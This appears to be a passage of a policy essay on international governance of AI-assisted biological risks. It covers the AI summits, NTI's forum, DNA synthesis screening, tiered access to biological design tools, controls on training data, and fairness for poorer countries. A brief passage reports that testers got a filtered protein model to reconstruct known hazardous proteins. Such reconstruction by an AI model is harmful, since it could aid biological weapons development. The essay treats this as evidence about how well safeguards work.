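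NTI's testing group and the institutes' network now both write voluntary guidance on how to test models and report the results. NTI's group differs in that it focuses on biology and includes Chinese evaluators, who are not part of the network. These differences are probably the best current argument for a separate forum.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The early summits addressed biology directly. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union jointly said they were "especially concerned" about risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology.

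Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further in Seoul six months later. They recognised that a model would pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. They affirmed the importance of the BWC and Resolution 1540, and they hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris. China did not join this statement.

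The thresholds were still unsettled when the Paris summit opened in February 2025. Yassif co-chaired an official side event there, held by NTI and RAND. One of its goals was a shared framework for deciding which AI capabilities posed unacceptable biological risks. The participants wanted technical experts to agree on these red lines and policymakers to back them. They also discussed having the safety institutes take part in NTI's forum. Yassif called the growing network of institutes "encouraging" and said outside experts should support its work.

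*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that the side event's participants preferred specific, measurable signs of danger to broad scenarios. The participants, like the US National Academies, also favoured if-then rules, which would let governments act before measuring the whole risk. They came from advanced industrial economies, a narrower group than NTI's forum.

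The summit's main statement reflected little of this interest. Transformer's *Leaked* reported before the summit that a draft "barely mentions AI risks". Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Yassif's side event put biology on the programme, but it did not get the summit's most important AI powers to support a common text.

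A year later, the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi won much wider support. 87 countries have now endorsed it, including the United States, China and Russia. It does not mention biological risk, and on security it recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. AI companies made separate voluntary pledges, including one to produce evidence about how people use AI.

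The summits gained signatures as they stopped discussing biology. This may be partly because a larger group can agree more easily on access to AI than on which models are too dangerous, but the hosts' priorities also changed. Summits are now the weakest part of the design. Institutes can keep testing without a new declaration, but governments have to adopt a common red line, and no summit has produced one for biology.

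### Should the forum be official?

Severance, Yassif and their colleagues suggest "building greater international support" for NTI's forum, although it is voluntary and the Munich participants wanted an official one. Yassif led NTI's biological programme when she signed that recommendation, so she was asking for support for her own team's project. At least two of the 14 participants in the exercise, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, are also listed as members of the forum. Diggans had taken part in the 2023 study and reviewed the report that first proposed the forum.

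Because of this overlap, the two reports are not independent evidence of demand for NTI's forum. The overlap is unsurprising in a small field and doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but an endorsement from a government that had compared the forum with the alternatives would be more persuasive.

Unofficial talks have a good precedent. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes how the Pugwash Conferences, a dialogue among scientists, influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. People from rival countries can often speak more freely when they don't represent their governments. One of the experts interviewed in 2023 thought a formal mechanism independent of governments would be best placed to share sensitive information while keeping it from spreading further. Others wanted the most sensitive work done inside intelligence or security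 agencies.

Pugwash mattered because governments later negotiated treaties, and NTI's forum likewise needs someone with authority to adopt its ideas. The Munich participants strongly supported norms led by the scientific community, but several warned that codes of conduct can become "security theater", which looks like protection but doesn't stop a determined attacker. Government funders could enforce a code by refusing grants to developers who ignore it. This would give the forum most of the benefit of official status without requiring diplomats to run it.

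In the white paper, NTI said that to justify remaining an independent organisation, the forum would need to show that it can develop effective safeguards and that important stakeholders are adopting them. NTI also wanted the forum to become a separate entity with its own staff within two to three years, or by mid-2027 at the latest. In August 2026, NTI was still convening the forum's working groups and deciding who could join the newest one. The forum has produced useful technical work, but it has not yet publicly shown that important stakeholders are adopting its safeguards.

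### Would an international agency be better?

A few of the experts Carter and colleagues interviewed wanted a formal body for AI safety, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others thought AI was poorly suited to central oversight because it changes too fast and involves too many industries, kinds of risk and existing regulators. Carter and colleagues recommended the forum instead.

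The objection about speed is strongest against detailed technical rules. If an AI agency took two years to write a standard, as ICAO does, the standard would probably be out of date by the time it appeared. The objection applies less to inspection, because an agency could check that a company had run the tests it promised while experts kept the tests current. NTI thought a faster version of ICAO's process might be possible.

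The objection about breadth is weaker here, because an agency could limit itself to biological misuse. But its inspectors could not keep track of freely shared design tools. They could realistically audit only the few companies that build the largest models, and those companies' governments can already regulate them.

The main benefit of an international inspection agency would be trust between rivals. If inspectors confirmed that both American and Chinese companies tested their models properly, neither government would have to fear that caution was putting it behind. A voluntary forum can't offer that assurance because it has no right to inspect companies. An agency would be very useful if competition is as dangerous as NTI's leaders say, but that competition also makes governments unlikely to create one.

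NTI's white paper notes that all ICAO members can attend its assembly, but a smaller council, which includes the states of "chief importance" in air transport, makes decisions between sessions. A similar council might persuade the United States and China to join an AI agency, but it would give countries without large AI industries less influence.

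## How could common standards work for poorer countries too?

Common standards could work for poorer countries if someone helps to pay for them, and if the people applying them don't mistake a lack of money for a lack of legitimacy. The standards would cover how companies screen DNA orders, how evaluators test AI models, and who may use the riskiest design tools and data. Security and equity sometimes compete in practice, although Severance and colleagues, including Yassif, wrote in their 2025 report that the two "are not competing objectives". A check that stops an impostor also takes up honest scientists' time, and it takes up the most where institutions are weakest.

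Many countries have almost no oversight to build on. In a passage from The Economist quoted in *The Economist published an op-ed by Jaime Yassif (NTI)*, Yassif wrote that 94 percent of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research as of 2021. The figure, from the Global Health Security Index of 195 countries, concerns laboratory research, not AI tools.

According to the Africa Health Security Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), six of Africa's 54 countries now report having an agency responsible for overseeing dual-use research, up from none in 2021. None has a law that requires such oversight. But change can come quickly when a government makes it a priority. South Africa's score for biosecurity as a whole rose from 6 to 54 out of 100 in five years.

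### What poorer countries have at stake

The Munich exercise's model gives a rough idea of how unequal an engineered pandemic could be. The modellers assumed that one infected person in ten would need a ventilator and that anyone who needed one but didn't get it would die. They used numbers of intensive-care beds to estimate the supply of ventilators at 3.1 per 100,000 people in the World Health Organization's African region, 21.5 in the Americas, and only 2.4 in the South-East Asian region, which includes India. They also assumed that each patient would use a ventilator for 28 days, so the African region, with a population of 1.16 billion, could ventilate about 1,300 new patients a day.

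The model also had vaccination starting on day 400, at 4 million doses a day worldwide. At that rate, giving one dose to each of the model's 7.9 billion people would take over five years. The report describes the rate as close to the Covid peak, but this seems to be a mistake, since countries gave roughly 9 billion Covid doses in 2021, or about 25 million a day. At that speed, everyone could get a dose in less than a year. The ventilator figures therefore illustrate inequality better, especially since the model's single global vaccination rate doesn't show which countries would wait longest.

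Evidence from outside the scenario also suggests that African countries would struggle to get vaccines and drugs to people. They scored an average of 56.5 out of 100 for testing and approving these products but 20.7 for deploying them, according to NTI's *Africa's Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared*. Only 22 percent of the countries had public plans for a surge in medical supplies.

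Poorer countries would also lose if safeguards were too strict. The Munich participants warned that such safeguards could widen the gap between countries in science and pandemic preparedness.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis screening is the most developed of the proposed standards. IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, counts more than 700 companies in 81 countries that provide synthetic DNA or RNA. More than 500 of them need to screen orders to be sure of complying with local policies. These policies include export controls and pathogen licences, so a company may need to screen even where no law mentions screening. At least seven African countries have active DNA synthesis markets, and none of them requires screening.

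Yassif presented NTI's plans for IBBIS in her Economist article. IBBIS now promotes common standards so that screening methods don't fragment, as its *International Screening Standards* explains. Companies have a financial reason to want common standards. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a commentary on a paper co-written by IBBIS's Tessa Alexanian, points out that companies that skip screening can undercut careful competitors on price and speed. A poor country that required screening on its own might burden its companies while customers ordered from abroad.

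IBBIS also offers an open-source screening tool, described in the Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding gene synthesis*. A small company could use it without buying software, but would still have to pay someone trained to review suspicious orders.

Peresson (2025) noted in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* that the existing International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard, ISO 20688-2, outlines the expected screening but gives few details. Companies therefore have to work out much for themselves. In June 2026, ISO (2026) listed a standard devoted to screening, which was still at the preliminary stage. It would only recommend approaches, so governments or customers would have to make it compulsory.

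Common reporting rules for model evaluations would also help. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI institutes, and most poorer countries will have to rely on tests that others run, so they especially need reports they can compare.

### Who may use a high-risk tool?

Managed access means letting people use a tool only after checks that grow stricter with its potential for misuse. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) is NTI's most detailed plan for this. Yassif gave feedback on the paper but did not write it. When it came out, she told NTI that managed access could apply "in a targeted way to the most powerful models".

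Developers would assign each tool a risk level according to how much it could help someone cause harm. A tool might belong at a higher level if its developers trained it on new experimental data, or if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature or work across many organisms. The rules also depend on how people access the tool. People who download the full model can remove its safeguards and pass on copies, whereas an application programming interface (API) lets them send requests to a model on the host's computers, where the host can monitor those requests.

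| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Learns from many kinds of protein or genome, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
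| 4, high | Learns from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory data on what variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

### A request from a small university

A virologist at a small African university who is studying a virus that circulates nearby might want to download a level 4 model to learn which variants a vaccine should cover.

The host first gives her email address and affiliation. She uses a personal account because the university's mail server is unreliable, so an automated filter rejects her. Under the framework, she could show that she belongs to a relevant scientific group, or explain her affiliation and point to the university's website. But software may not be able to assess an explanation, so one expert Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted a human to evaluate this kind of information.

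Next, the host confirms her identity by video call or from a government document and looks for signs that she belongs to the scientific community. It might check her publications, conference talks or ORCID record, an online identifier for researchers. She has published little because she teaches most of the week, but here too a reasonable explanation can count in her favor.

To download a level 4 model, she must also show that she has a specific project. The host may ask for grant documents, evidence that her institution supports or oversees the work, or the name of a colleague who knows her plans. She has no grant, and her university has no biosafety committee. Forty-eight of Africa's 54 countries also lack a national agency for dual-use research that could vouch for her. A colleague can confirm the project, but the host must then decide whether to trust a second person it doesn't know.

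The simplest remedy is to offer her the API. She would need a good reason to use the model but not a documented project, and the host would supply the computing power. Carter and Butchello argue that an API can reach more people than an open download, because a download is of little use to someone without the skills or hardware to run it. With an API, she may be unable to inspect the model fully or adapt it to her virus, although some APIs let users add their own data.

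She also needs a way to challenge a refusal. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose guaranteed response times for requests to access sensitive data, and appeals to a neutral arbiter. They point to the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. The same protections would suit requests to use design tools.

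Another approach is to let institutions vouch for their own staff. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) recommends this because research institutions already vet people through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics review. That would work well at a large university, but it would exclude our virologist for the same reason. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform could instead rely on an existing community, such as the scientists who share a funder, which would suit her better. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research internationally, has already committed to building a platform with equitable access.

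Flexible rules create a security problem because a group like KILL-9, the fictional attackers in the Munich exercise, could produce a website, a plausible explanation and a helpful colleague. Applicants with unusual paperwork should therefore get a more careful review, which requires paid staff.

Even if the virologist gets her design, she may face a harder check when she orders the DNA. Suppliers often ask for proof that a customer's institution is legitimate, and for a biosafety officer's signature, when a sequence resembles one from a pathogen or toxin. Fairer access to AI tools will help her much less if DNA suppliers don't make similar allowances.

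The framework could also burden scientists in poorer countries who build tools. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that developers at institutions with few resources may struggle to maintain even the simple registration that level 2 requires. They want funders to provide free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for new platforms. Some foreign scientists might also find it difficult to use a platform that belongs to the US government.

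### How opinion on data controls has moved

The Munich participants liked managed access best of the safeguards they discussed. They rated it moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if done properly. They thought screening built into design tools could be fairly effective but was less feasible, and one said that current versions "aren't very good". Codes of conduct seemed easy to introduce, but there was concern about "security theater".

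Controls on training data got the least support. Participants disagreed about whether such controls would work and consistently rated their feasibility as low, because so much biological data is already public. Most wanted to reject the idea or explore it only in very limited contexts.

Support for data controls has since grown elsewhere. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) had already listed excluding virus and toxin data from training as an option. After a 2025 conference marking 50 years since geneticists met at Asilomar to discuss the safety of their field, more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in a statement Yassif signed. In February 2026 she wrote for NTI that access to data should depend on the risk the data presents.

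Yassif and the Munich participants disagree less than it seems. Yassif agrees that removing public data would probably be futile, and adds that it could harm public health. Her proposal concerns the very large datasets that scientists have yet to produce. According to the exercise report, the participants said little about future or privately held data, so it is hard to tell how many of them would object to her proposal.

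Bloomfield and colleagues have worked out such a system in detail, with five levels for new pathogen data. Level 0 includes the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 4 includes data on what makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains. For the two highest levels, approved researchers would run their code in a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data.

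The evidence that data controls work is promising but mixed. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, performed poorly on human viruses after its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But some of Bloomfield's co-authors found that further training on human viruses improved its predictions, so the controls work only if that data is hard to get. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a more serious weakness. The developers of the protein model ESM3 had removed sensitive sequences from its training data, but testers still got it to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts.

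For poorer countries, much depends on how common standards treat data from their own laboratories. Forty-eight African countries now have some capacity for genomic sequencing, so the standards would regulate scientists there who produce data as well as those who use it. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which would protect the research that African countries need most urgently. But they also want secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models, and they ask the US Congress to pay for a platform that small laboratories could use. Laboratories outside the United States would need either access to that platform or money for their own.

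### Article X and conditions on aid

Governments that want wider access have a legal argument in Article X of the BWC, which commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biology. Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. The dispute in Geneva over refused sales is largely about how to balance these two duties. An AI model could plausibly count as scientific information under Article X. But the treaty binds only governments, so our virologist could not use it against a company that turned her down.

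In discussing possible incentives in the 2025 exercise report, Severance and colleagues write that international assistance should go only to countries that show a commitment to peaceful research and follow international norms, standards and best practices. This conflicts with a generous reading of Article X. The idea isn't one of the report's four recommendations, and they don't define what would count as commitment.

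The definition would greatly affect how many countries qualify. Forty-nine of Africa's 54 countries have ratified the BWC, so a rule based on ratification would exclude five. Only 34 submit the treaty's confidence-building forms, so a rule based on those would exclude 20. If donors required a law on the oversight of dual-use research, they would exclude all 54. Some of those governments need the aid to build the oversight that donors want. It would make more sense for donors to pay for the first steps and make later funding depend on progress.

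Butchello, writing for NTI without Yassif before the 2026 summit in New Delhi, supports a version of this for research grants. Funders in the International Bio Funders Compact require safeguards in the projects they support and help pay for those safeguards. Butchello also advises India to regulate high-risk work such as pathogen research, but to regulate most agricultural biotechnology and biomanufacturing lightly.

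The African contributors to the Africa Health Security Index focus more on control over priorities and money than on AI. Judith Omumbo of the Science for Africa Foundation, which co-leads the index, wants African countries to "lead, rather than follow" in global health security. Wilmot James, a former South African member of parliament, urges governments to prioritise resources as foreign aid declines. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, wants domestic and regional sources to fund at least 60 percent of biosecurity and biosafety activities by 2030. An article in Daily Maverick (2026), a South African outlet, does discuss AI and calls for a biosecurity workforce that can deal with engineered pathogens as well as familiar threats.

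NTI's *Risky Business*, a blog post published before the Paris summit, looked at 141 countries in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Only 27 percent had a national AI strategy, and none of the strategies addressed biosecurity. The post urges these governments to include biosecurity in their strategies and to press for regulation in the richer countries where companies develop most of the models. Pressing for regulation is practical for a government without an AI industry, but poorer countries will still need their own DNA screening and laboratory oversight to deal with design tools that anyone can download.
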